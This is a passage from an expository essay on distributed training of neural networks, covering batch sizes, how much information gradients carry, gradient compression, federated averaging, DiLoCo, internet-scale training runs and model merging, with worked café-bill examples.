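Two papers from 2026 challenge the trade-off equation, which implies that the smallest batch always needs the least text to reach a given loss. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied training schedules that keep the step size constant for most of the run, as many developers now do. They found that a larger batch needed more text than a smaller one to reach an easy target, but less to reach a hard one. This is probably because the noisier gradients from a small batch keep shifting the weights, which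 matters more once the remaining improvements are small. When they increased the batch from two million to six million tokens during training, the loss stayed below that of a run with a constant four million.

In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula for loss with separate terms for the batch size and the number of steps. According to the formula, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for D tokens of text is 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, or about 1.1 million tokens for 100 billion tokens of text. However, on one of his two datasets, the fit implied that a large enough model with enough text could predict language almost perfectly, which contradicts Shannon's measurements of how unpredictable language is. The batch-size result is more credible because it nearly matches an earlier estimate from the same training runs by a different method.

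These findings slightly strengthen the case for large batches, since a larger batch can produce a better model from the same text as well as shorten training. Many copies are still equivalent to one, because a single machine would get the same improvement by accumulating gradients over the larger batch before each update.

For training on ten trillion tokens, Schaipp's formula gives a best batch size of about 15 million tokens, and the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 30 million. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, but they are close to the batch sizes developers use. According to *LIBRA* (2026), a paper on adjusting the batch size during training, Meta's Llama 3 began with batches of 4 million tokens and ended with 16 million. MiniMax-01 went from 16 million to 128 million.

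The limit on batch size also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA, compares AdamW with two newer optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a grid instead of a list of separate numbers. The newer optimizers worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, whereas AdamW got worse. Most of the models tested send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights, called experts. In one model, each token uses 6 of 128 experts, so a batch of 25 million tokens gives the average expert only about 1.2 million. That makes a huge batch easier to use than it would be in a network where every weight processes every token.

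NVIDIA's standard batch was 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so at most 3,072 copies could each process a whole sequence. With sequences of the same length, a batch of 100 million tokens would raise the limit to about 12,000 copies. Hinton's thousands of copies are therefore realistic.

If a million copies each took one sequence of 8,192 tokens per step, they would get through ten trillion tokens in only about 1,200 steps. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports results for a much smaller model trained in about that many steps. With 2.5 billion tokens of text and the AdamW optimizer, 4,750 steps gave a loss of 3.370, which is about as uncertain as a choice among 29 equally likely tokens. Making the batch four times larger and cutting the steps to about 1,190 raised the loss to 3.956, or a choice among 52. With the paper's own optimizer, the same change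 raised the loss only from 3.309 to 3.364.

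## How much information the exchanged numbers carry

A copy with the same weights could recompute a gradient from the text that produced it, whether that text is one sentence or a whole batch, so the gradient can't contain more information than the text.

Suppose a batch has 4 million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token takes at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits, so the whole batch takes at most 66 million bits. Some training methods also make random choices, such as switching off part of the network for one step, but the computer generates these from a seed of perhaps 64 bits, which the sender could attach to the text. The gradient of a trillion-weight network, at 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, is at least 240,000 times longer than the shortest message that would do the same job. If a thousand copies divide the batch, each copy's gradient depends on only 4,000 tokens, or 66,000 bits, but is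 still 1.6 × 10¹³ bits long.

The true information content is lower still, because the copies are good at predicting text. Like Shannon's subject and his identical twin, a sender and receiver with the same language model need to exchange only what the model fails to predict. A model with a loss of 2.3 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so each token carries an average of 3.3 bits. At that rate, the batch carries about 13 million bits. At Hinton's figure of a hundred bits a sentence, that is equivalent to 130,000 sentences, roughly the number in a batch of this size.

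The copies could instead send one another the text, which is 66 million bits. This would take less than a second over the home connection, while sending the gradients of a single step would take almost four days. But every copy would then have to process the whole batch, so training with a thousand copies would take as long as training with one.

### Recovering examples from a gradient

A gradient from a small amount of data can contain nearly all of that data. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) described an attack that starts with a made-up example and calculates the gradient it would produce. The attacker then adjusts the example until its gradient matches the one a copy sent. The attack recovered images with pixel-level accuracy and text token by token. Until then, people had widely believed that copies could share gradients without revealing their training data.

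Even the café's gradients reveal a lot about the receipts. Copy A's first gradient was (−16, 0), and the zero shows that the customer bought no buns. The −16 is −2 times the number of coffees times the shortfall in the predicted bill, so the number of coffees times the shortfall is 8. If the bill was in whole dollars, only four receipts are possible: one coffee for $9, two for $6, four for $6 or eight for $9. A large network's gradient has millions of entries or more, and each can rule out further possibilities.

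The attacker needs the network's design and current weights, which every copy in a training run has. The gradient also has to come from very few examples. The café's mean gradient, (−8, −8), fits many different pairs of receipts, and a mean over thousands of documents should be far harder to reverse. Even with favourable data, the attack can fail. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) reported that the attack has difficulty converging and often recovers the wrong labels.

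Zhao and colleagues found a way to recover the label with certainty from a single example's gradient if the network is a classifier trained in the usual way, with one correct answer per example. The gradient for each output's score is the probability the network gave that output, minus 1 if the output is the correct answer, so the correct answer is the only output with a negative gradient.

Zhu and colleagues found that the most effective defence that left the training settings unchanged was to prune the gradient by replacing its small entries with zeros. Engineers do much the same to shorten the messages.

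### Sending part of the gradient and keeping the rest

A general-purpose compression program can't compress the numbers to anywhere near the 66-million-bit limit, because it doesn't have the text that produced them and can only use patterns in the numbers themselves. The method in *ZipCCL* (2026), for example, uses the fact that gradients and weights roughly follow a bell curve, which makes part of each number predictable. The receiver can still rebuild every number exactly. Most of the larger savings come from discarding some of the information.

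Seide, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training*, trained speech recognizers whose copies sent one bit for each entry in the gradient. They lost little or no accuracy, provided that each copy remembered its rounding errors and added them to its next gradient. This technique is known as error feedback. If g is the new gradient and e is what the copy has kept from earlier steps, then

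sent = compress(g + e)

new e = g + e − sent

Suppose a café copy computes the gradient (−5, −3) in every round but can send only one of the two numbers. It sends whichever is larger in size and keeps the other:

| Round | Coffee and bun totals | Sent | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5, −3 | −5 for coffee | −3 for buns |
| 2 | −5, −6 | −6 for buns | −5 for coffee |
| 3 | −10, −3 | −10 for coffee | −3 for buns |

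After three rounds, the copy has sent everything it computed except the last −3 for buns. Without error feedback, it would have sent the coffee number every time, and the bun price would never have changed.

Error feedback works because training produces a new gradient for the same weights at every step, so a copy can always correct an omission in a later message. *Echo* (2026) contrasts this with the intermediate results that processors exchange when they share the work of a single copy. The next layer uses each of those results once, so ordinary error feedback has no later message in which to correct an error.

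In *Deep Gradient Compression*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2017) took the idea much further. Each copy sent only the largest 0.1% of the gradient's entries and saved up the rest until they were large enough to send. On networks for recognizing images, recognizing speech and predicting text, this made the messages 277 to 608 times smaller without reducing accuracy. The language model's gradient shrank from 194.68 megabytes to 0.42, and the model's predictions improved very slightly. The messages shrank by less than a factor of 1,000 because each copy also had to send the positions of the entries.

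Each message held so few entries that most weights changed only once every 600 to 1,000 steps. Saving up a weight's gradients is similar to using a larger batch for that weight, which networks often tolerate well. But the saved gradients come from older versions of the network and may no longer point in the right direction. A simple version of the method lost more than 1% accuracy on one set of images. Lin and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by correcting for the delay and by sending a much larger share of the entries early in training, when the network changes fastest.

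### Compression in language models

These early networks were small, and the language model had about 49 million weights. Today's language models are also harder to train this way because of their optimizers. Adam sets the step size for each weight from the sizes of its recent gradients, so a large, out-of-date entry can disturb several later steps. *LoCo* (2024) reports that 4-bit gradients worked as well as full-precision ones, but that 1-bit versions of Adam were very unstable on models with billions of weights.

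In *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), the copies send parts of their momentum, a running total of recent gradients. Each copy divides the momentum into blocks of 4,096 numbers, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns (as the JPEG format does with pictures) and sends only the strongest few. The rest stays in the running total, so the momentum also provides the error feedback. With eight patterns per block, training a model of about 300 million weights required 7.49 megabytes of communication per processor at each step instead of 636.9. After 100 billion tokens, the model scored slightly higher on all three question-answering tests than one trained with AdamW.

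That comparison may make DeMo look better than it is, since the researchers lacked the resources to tune AdamW's step size over the full run. While testing a competing method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) found that DeMo gave a worse loss than AdamW, 2.83 compared with 2.69.

In *SCAPE*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result with an exchange at every step. They trained a model of 500 million weights on 32 processors, which exchanged only 1% of the entries at each step after a warm-up period. They used AdamS, a variant of Adam, because AdamW let the unsent gradients build up too much. The loss on new text was 2.31, compared with 2.30 for uncompressed AdamW and 2.32 for uncompressed AdamS. Training took 1.40 days instead of 2.47, which is an unusually large saving. *Pier* (2025) puts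 the practical benefit of compression at 10–20% of training time if the model has to remain as good.

The loss on the training text rose more, from 2.10 with AdamW to 2.17. The run went through a dataset of about six billion tokens roughly 70 times, so the model had many chances to memorize it. Perhaps some of what the copies left out would only have helped them memorize particular passages. That would fit with pruning's success as a defence against data recovery, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

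Sarfi and colleagues trained eight copies of a 512-million-weight model that communicated once every 15 steps. At each exchange, a copy sent only the largest 3.12% of the changes in its weights, using two bits for each value. The message was 17.2 megabytes, compared with 1.02 gigabytes for an ordinary gradient. Over the whole run, each copy sent about 2.8 gigabytes instead of 2.5 terabytes, almost 900 times less, and the final loss was 2.70 instead of 2.69.

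Two bits per value worked as well as 32, but one bit raised the loss to 4.79. The loss also depended on which entries the copies sent. Sending a random 3.12% of the entries gave a loss of 2.98.

Between exchanges, each copy processed 7.9 million tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which is at most 118 million bits, or 14.7 megabytes. The compressed message was only 17% larger than that. The model still reached a loss of 2.79 with messages of 5.45 megabytes, about a third of the size of the text.

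The gap is wider for larger networks, because the message gets longer with more weights, while the information in it depends on the amount of text. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to train a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Each participant sent 64 of every 4,096 entries, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each message was about 16 billion bits, 1/146 of the size needed to send every entry at 32 bits. Each participant had processed 11.8 million tokens since the last exchange, or at most 212 million bits of text. Even after compression, the message was therefore at least 74 times the size of the text.

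The resulting model performs roughly as well as others of its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2-70B did better on several other tests, and the two models used different data, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate loss in performance from compression.

Occasionally, the exchanged data can be made much smaller without losing any information. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, in which a model that has already learned from text practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. About 99% of the weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, are unchanged after a step, because most updates are too small to alter the rounded number. Averaged over all the model's weights, an efficient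 list of the changed ones would need about 0.08 bits per weight for their positions and 0.16 for their new values. The receiver could then recover every stored weight exactly from roughly a quarter of a bit per weight instead of 16.

### How much the weights can store

A weight that takes up 16 bits of computer memory holds much less than 16 bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), measured this by training models on artificial facts like "the capital of the USA is Washington, D.C." Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits each one contained. A birthday picked from 365 days, for example, contains 8.5 bits. The models could store up to about two bits of such knowledge per weight, even when each weight had only eight bits of memory. A model with seven billion weights could therefore store about 14 billion bits, which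 by the researchers' estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data. Random data has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it, and the number of bits the model saves in describing the data is the number it has stored. With larger datasets, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. This may be higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure partly because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could use to answer questions, which is a harder test than reproducing a sequence.

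Other experiments have given lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for a different family of models, which had to memorize random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports up to 2.00 bits per weight for adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. That figure is a lower bound, because the adapters might have stored more with longer training.

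If these rates hold for much larger networks, a trillion weights can store between about 0.8 and 3.6 trillion bits. A single gradient is 16 trillion bits, more than four times the highest estimate, so no network could retain everything its copies exchange in even one step. Training on ten trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 2.5 million steps. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, the network can store an average of only 1.4 million bits from each step, less than a ten-millionth of the gradient.

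These experiments measure how much a network can memorize, but networks also learn general patterns. A rule of grammar, for example, may take very few bits and improve millions of predictions. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until their capacity is full, then begin to generalize and memorize less about individual examples. Most of a gradient's value may therefore come from patterns that many examples share.

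Hinton's trillion bits is a reasonable estimate of what a new machine gains when it receives the weights of a trained trillion-weight model. The file is 16 trillion bits long and could plausibly hold a trillion bits or more of knowledge. Copies that have trained together already have nearly all of that knowledge, so each exchange can add only what is new in the latest batch, which is closer to 13 million bits.

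## Copies that train apart and average occasionally

Copies that exchange gradients at every step stay identical. The students in Hinton's analogy, by contrast, take separate courses and learn a good deal before they pool their knowledge. The nearest equivalent for neural networks is to let each copy take many training steps on its own data before averaging the weights.

Suppose copy A in the café trains alone on its coffee receipt. After five steps, its coffee price is within a tenth of a cent of $3, while its bun price is still $2. Copy B gets buns right at $4 and leaves coffee at $1. Averaging the two gives $2 for coffee and $3 for buns, so each copy gains half of what the other learned but loses half of what it learned itself. Each further round halves the remaining gap, and after ten rounds both prices are right to within a fifth of a cent.

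The dilution gets worse with more copies. If a thousand copies each learned the price of a different item, the average would keep only a thousandth of each copy's change. Some methods make up for this by moving the shared weights further than the average change.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed a method for phones, which hold photos and messages that their owners may not want to upload. In each round, a server picks some phones at random and sends them the current weights. Each phone trains on its own data, perhaps going through it several times, and sends back its new weights. The server then takes the average, giving more influence to phones with more data:

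w_new = Σ (nₖ/n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the weights from phone k, nₖ is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total number of examples on all the phones in the round. The researchers called this federated averaging. If each phone takes only one step, using all its data at once, the result is the same as gradient averaging. As with gradients, a phone's message can't contain more information than the data used to compute it.

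In one experiment, 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits were divided among 100 simulated phones, ten of which took part in each round. The phones needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when they exchanged gradients, but only 18 when each took about 1,200 training steps between exchanges. With the longer training, each participating phone went through its pictures 20 times per round instead of once, but the total computation still fell because there were so few rounds.

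A larger test trained a network to predict the next word, using ten million social media posts by more than 500,000 authors. Each author's posts were on a separate simulated phone. With 200 phones per round, federated averaging took 35 rounds to reach the accuracy that gradient averaging reached in 820.

### Starting from the same weights

Averaging might not work after so much separate training, so McMahan and colleagues tested it on two small digit classifiers, each trained on a different set of 600 pictures. Each network took 240 steps, about enough to start memorizing its own pictures. The researchers then mixed the two networks' weights in various proportions and measured the error of each mixture on the full training set.

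Averaging the two networks' weights equally produced a network that did much better than either one if they had started from the same random weights, but much worse than either if they had started from different ones. With different starts, weights at the same position in the two networks didn't play the same role. A shared starting point was enough for averaging to help, even though it was random and contained no knowledge.

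Federated averaging meets this condition in every round, because the phones begin with the weights the server has just sent them. The method can still fail if the phones train for too long between exchanges. In a test on Shakespeare's plays, networks that made very many passes through their own lines before each exchange stopped improving or got worse.

### Why copies drift apart

McMahan and colleagues also sorted the digits before dividing them, so that most phones had examples of only two digits. The shared network still reached 99% accuracy on all ten. This directly supports Hinton's claim, since a phone that had processed only threes and sevens ended up with a network that recognized the other eight digits. But training took 173 rounds instead of 18, and with some settings federated averaging took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as gradient averaging.

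The problem appears in the café example if the network has a single weight, the price of a coffee, and its copies are in two branches with different prices. Copy A's branch charges $2 per coffee and each customer buys one, while copy B's branch charges $4 and each customer buys three. No single price fits both branches, but $3.80 gives the lowest average squared error. It is closer to $4 because an error in the price is tripled on a bill for three coffees.

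Copies that averaged gradients at every step would reach $3.80. If they train apart instead, copy A settles on $2 and copy B on $4, and their average is $3. The mean squared error is then 5 instead of 1.8. Further rounds don't help, because from $3 the copies go back to $2 and $4.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this client drift and propose a correction. Each copy keeps a record cᵢ of its own recent gradient, and the server keeps the mean, c, of all these records. When copy i computes a new gradient gᵢ, it trains with

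gᵢ − cᵢ + c

so it replaces its own usual direction with everyone's average direction. At a price of $3, copy A's gradient is 2 and copy B's is −18, with a mean of −8. On its own, copy A would lower the price. With the correction, its gradient is 2 − 2 − 8 = −8, the same as copy B's, and both raise the price. At $3.80, the two gradients are 3.6 and −3.6, both corrected gradients are zero, and the copies stop. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines the ideal correction in just this way, as the one that makes each copy's gradient zero at the shared optimum. The copies have to take fairly small steps, since their records go out of date as they move, and each message is twice as long because it includes the change in the record.

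Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on handwritten characters divided among 100 simulated devices, counting the rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy. In one version, they sorted the data so that each device had only a few kinds of character. In the other, they shuffled 10% of the data and sorted the rest.

| Passes through own data per round | Federated averaging, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | Federated averaging, 10% shuffled | SCAFFOLD, 10% shuffled |
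|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

Exchanging gradients took 317 rounds with the sorted data and 365 with the partly shuffled data. When the devices' data had almost nothing in common, training apart for longer made federated averaging slower, and even SCAFFOLD lost most of its advantage. When the data had a little in common, training apart for longer made federated averaging faster, and SCAFFOLD's advantage was larger.

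This classifier had no hidden layer. In a preliminary test with a small neural network and sorted data, accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 78.7% for federated averaging, 80.1% for SCAFFOLD and 76.6% for exchanging gradients. Drift may therefore do less harm in larger networks.

Natural differences between people's data can also be much milder than the differences created by sorting data. In the Shakespeare experiment, each of 1,146 simulated devices had the lines of one character. Federated averaging cut the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41, a bigger reduction than when the researchers shuffled the lines. They suspected this was because a few characters have many lines to train on.

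### DiLoCo

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted federated averaging to language models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo* (short for distributed low-communication), described a method with two layers of training. Each of k workers starts with the same weights, w_old, and takes H ordinary steps on its own text with the AdamW optimizer. These are the inner steps. The workers then compute how far they have moved, on average:

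Δ = (1/k) × Σ (w_old − wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the set of weights that worker i has reached. DiLoCo treats Δ as if it were a gradient, which the researchers call the outer gradient, and makes one outer step with a method called Nesterov momentum. With the researchers' settings, the usual form of that step is

v = 0.9 × v_old + Δ

w_new = w_old − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v)

The running total v carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. Every worker then receives w_new and begins another H steps.

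In the café with separate coffee and bun receipts, Δ is −1 for each price after the first round. Plain averaging would raise both prices by $1, whereas DiLoCo raises them by 0.7 × 1.9, or $1.33, which makes up for some of the change lost in averaging. In such a simple problem, momentum soon becomes unhelpful, and the second round overshoots both prices by about 34 cents. Momentum is more helpful in training a language model, because each worker moves in a somewhat random direction, so a direction that persists from round to round is more likely to be right.

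Several other methods are special cases of DiLoCo. It becomes federated averaging if the outer optimizer uses no momentum and a step size of 1. If each copy also takes only one inner step of plain gradient descent between averages, it becomes gradient averaging.

In the main experiment, a model with 150 million weights first trained for 24,000 steps on web text. Eight workers then each trained for 64,000 more steps, exchanging weights every 500 steps. The researchers measured perplexity, where lower is better. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions.

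| Method | Relative computation | Relative time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16.23 |
| Eight workers averaging gradients | 8 | 1 | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| Eight workers using DiLoCo | 8 | 1 | 128 | 15.02 |
| One worker taking eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 0 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo therefore did slightly better than gradient averaging with 500 times less communication. But one worker that took all the steps in sequence did even better with the same amount of computation. Pooling saves time, but here it slightly reduced quality. A commenter in the forum discussion *INTELLECT-1 Release* objects that the ordinary single-worker run stops too early to show how efficiently the eight workers used their computation. The last row of the table resolves much of that objection.

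Less frequent exchange probably doesn't explain why DiLoCo did better than gradient averaging, because the researchers found that a single worker also improved when it applied the outer step to its own progress every 500 steps.

Waiting between exchanges also brings the size of each message much closer to the amount of information in the text processed since the last exchange. At 16 bits per weight, each worker's message is 2.4 billion bits. In 500 steps, a worker processes about 262 million tokens. At a perplexity of 15, each token carries about 3.9 bits, so the text contains about a billion bits of new information, and the message is only about 2.4 times as long.

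To make the workers' training data differ more, Douillard and colleagues used a trained model to group the web pages into clusters of similar text and gave each worker its own cluster. The results in the table come from this version. The workers' changes then had less in common, but the final perplexity was 15.02, compared with 15.08 when each worker got a random sample. Starting DiLoCo from random weights instead of a trained model raised the perplexity by only about 0.1.

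The method was also robust to reduced communication. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the perplexity by 2.9%, and blocking each worker's message at random half the time raised it by at most 2.1%. But going from eight workers to 64 lowered the perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, even though the 64 workers processed eight times as much text.

### Larger models and more copies

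In the 2023 experiments, each new worker brought its own supply of text. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, divided a fixed amount of text among the copies instead, which gives a clearer measure of what separate training costs. They exchanged weights every 30 steps and tuned each method separately. These are some of their losses on new text:

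| Weights | Gradient averaging | DiLoCo, 1 copy | DiLoCo, 2 copies | DiLoCo, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.351 |

The one-copy column is the fairest comparison for the columns to its right, because it includes the benefit of the outer step without any sharing. Splitting the text among eight copies raised the loss by 4.0% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. The increase may be smaller in larger networks because the copies' changes interfere with one another less, as Douillard and colleagues suggested in 2023.

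Charles and colleagues fitted curves to these results and predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would do better than gradient averaging in models with more than a few billion weights. They then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, and DiLoCo did better at both sizes with less than a hundredth of the communication.

The original method still sends all the weights at once, which requires a fast connection for a short time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the copies exchange a few layers at a time, keep training while the numbers are in transit and send only four bits per weight. The researchers trained two copies of a billion-weight model on 250 billion tokens, exchanging each layer every 100 steps. The new method and gradient averaging both reached a loss of 2.45, but gradient averaging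 exchanged 4,418 terabytes and the new method exchanged 11. Exchanging every 100 steps instead of every step cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and sending four-bit numbers cut it by another factor of four.

The researchers estimated that that run would take 1,097 hours with gradient averaging over a connection of one gigabit a second, and less than nine hours with their method. These times come from a simulation that models only the connection between sites. The main comparison in the experiment used just two copies, and the researchers said the most urgent question for future work was how to use more copies efficiently.

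### Training over the internet

According to *Agora* (2026), conventional large-scale training depends on a fast network with a fixed layout, identical processors, and a stable pool of hardware under one owner. People who pool their computers over the internet usually have none of these.

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using graphics processors on several continents and its own version of DiLoCo, as The Decoder reported in *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-weight model with heavily compressed messages, followed in 2026. Lidin and colleagues compare the two:

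| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Copies | up to 14 | 16.9 on average |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Training between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time per exchange | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent training | 82.1% | 94.5% |

Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B used connections of at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These speeds seem too slow for an exchange of 70 seconds. Uploading a message of 16 billion bits would take more than two minutes, and downloading the messages of 16 other copies would take more than eight minutes. Perhaps the limits applied to each of several machines at a site. The 94.5% figure is therefore less certain than it looks, although even ten minutes per exchange would leave the processors busy two thirds of the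 time.

Anyone with at least eight suitable processors could join Covenant-72B, and at least 70 participants joined at some point. A program called a validator checked each participant's work by applying their changes to the model and measuring whether the loss fell. It also tested whether the changes lowered the loss more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, and gave the participant a negative score if not. This was meant to catch people who copied someone else's changes instead of training. The test relies on each set of changes reflecting the particular text used to produce it.

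For most of the run, the copies applied the mean of the compressed changes, with an outer step of 1 and no momentum. Apart from the compression, this method is federated averaging. When progress slowed late in training, reducing the outer step to 0.65 helped.

Neither model has a counterpart trained on the same text in a data centre, so it is uncertain how much quality was lost. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%, while Meta's slightly smaller LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7% after training on twice as much text. On most of the other tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, these two models were within a few points of each other. Covenant-72B trained on about a fifth less text than K2, a 65-billion-weight model from a conventional cluster, and scored higher on three of seven tests and lower on the other four. The best controlled evidence for Covenant-72B's method is still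 Sarfi and colleagues' experiment with a 512-million-weight model, in which the loss rose by only 0.01.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced in April that it had trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It used Decoupled DiLoCo, a new version of DiLoCo designed to keep working when some hardware fails. The company says that models trained this way matched conventionally trained models on its benchmarks. This is a stronger claim about quality than anyone has made for the volunteer runs, but it comes from the method's developer.

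Several groups say they have trained the largest model over the internet, including Lidin and colleagues with Covenant-72B and Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, with a 100-billion-weight model. In an early training run, Cruz's system reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. It splits the model into 16 stages on different machines, so much of its traffic is intermediate results passing between parts of one network. This is an impressive use of scattered hardware, but weaker evidence on whether separate copies can pool what they learn. 0G, a company with a rival system, advertises a 107-billion-weight version of DiLoCo.

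Other researchers are trying to make training possible for people with less equipment. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a model with 2 billion weights on 16 separate processors, each with 48 gigabytes of memory, with results comparable to conventional training. In *SPICE* (2026), each copy exchanges a small part of its weights with some of the others, and the copies never compute an overall average. Exchanging fewer weights with more partners works better than exchanging more weights with fewer partners. This limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

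All these projects are small by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the largest internet runs, including INTELLECT-1 and the 40-billion-weight Consilience, used about 1,000 times less computation than centralized training. Covenant-72B came later but used only about 1.65 times as much computation as Consilience, as roughly measured by multiplying weights by tokens.

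### How much the copies' data differed

Most of these copies learned from similar text. Nearly all of Covenant-72B's training text came from one collection of web pages, and Charles and colleagues also gave every copy a share of one web collection. A copy trained on one random slice of the web learns roughly what it would have learned from another, so the copies tend to move in similar directions and averaging removes some of the noise. They are more like students who read different textbooks for the same course than like Hinton's students, who take a thousand different courses.

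The DiLoCo experiment with clustered text comes closer to Hinton's example, and its result is encouraging. But its clusters all came from a single web collection, and web pages on different subjects share most of their vocabulary and grammar. This shared language could have the same effect as partly shuffling the data in the experiments with sorted characters, which was enough to make long separate training useful.

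The results also suggest that copies with similar data can train apart for hundreds of steps with little loss in performance, while copies with very different data may need to exchange much more often. Hinton's description allows for this, since his copies train only briefly between exchanges. A thousand copies that each spent a year on a different subject before their first averaging would be much harder to combine.

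## Merging specialists trained from one base model

In Hinton's analogy, each student takes a different course. The most direct way to try this with neural networks is to copy one trained model many times, train each copy further on a different subject (fine-tuning), and average the weights once at the end. Researchers call this model merging. It is popular because separate teams can work at their own pace without pooling their data. It tests Hinton's claim harder than repeated averaging does, because there is no later round of training to correct a bad average.

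### Dilution and interference

Let w₀ be the weights of the base model and wᵢ the weights of specialist i. The difference between them, τᵢ = wᵢ − w₀, is the specialist's task vector, a list of everything that fine-tuning changed. The average of K specialists is then

(1/K) × Σ wᵢ = w₀ + (1/K) × Σ τᵢ

Averaging K copies shrinks each task vector to 1/K of its size, or 0.01% with 10,000 copies. In the 16-bit format that many developers use, neighbouring numbers differ by at least 0.4%, so rounding would erase almost every change that only one copy had made. Changes that all the copies made would keep their full size.

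One way to avoid the dilution is to add the task vectors instead of averaging them:

w = w₀ + λ × Σ τᵢ

The scaling factor λ is the same for every task. Setting it to 1/K gives the plain average, while 1 keeps every task vector at full size. Using λ = 1 works well if each specialist changed different weights, but if two changed the same weight, their changes can add together or cancel out. *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) calls such conflicts task interference.

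Suppose the café adds a cover charge to every bill:

bill = w₁ × coffees + w₂ × buns + w₃

The base model has coffee at $1, buns at $2 and no cover charge. The true figures are $3, $4 and $1. One copy trains on receipts for one or two coffees and the other on receipts for one or two buns, until each fits its own receipts exactly. Their task vectors are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), which overlap only in the cover charge.

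| Weights | Coffee | Bun | Cover charge | Bill for two coffees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | $1 | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Average of the specialists | $2 | $3 | $1 | $5 |
| Sum of the task vectors | $3 | $4 | $2 | $8 |
| True values | $3 | $4 | $1 | $7 |

The average has the right cover charge, because both copies learned it, but only half of each price rise. The sum has the right prices but counts the cover charge twice. Scaling the sum by λ = 0.8 brings the bill for one or two of either item to within 20 cents of the correct total. But with ten items and ten specialists, the sum would count the cover charge ten times. The best λ would be about 0.3, and the bills would still be off by 60 to 80 cents.

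Copies that average often during training avoid both problems, because each computes its next change from the merged weights. If the cover charge reached $2, both copies' bills would come out too high, and their next gradients would lower it. Dilution would only slow the copies down, as it did with the coffee and bun prices.

### Averaging copies that took the same course

The early experiments used models that are small or outdated by current standards, but they established most of what researchers know about merging.

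In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) started with the easiest case, in which every copy learns the same task. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model already trained to match pictures with text, 72 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in settings such as the step size and length of training. Averaging all 72 sets of weights gave a model with 79.97% accuracy, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%.

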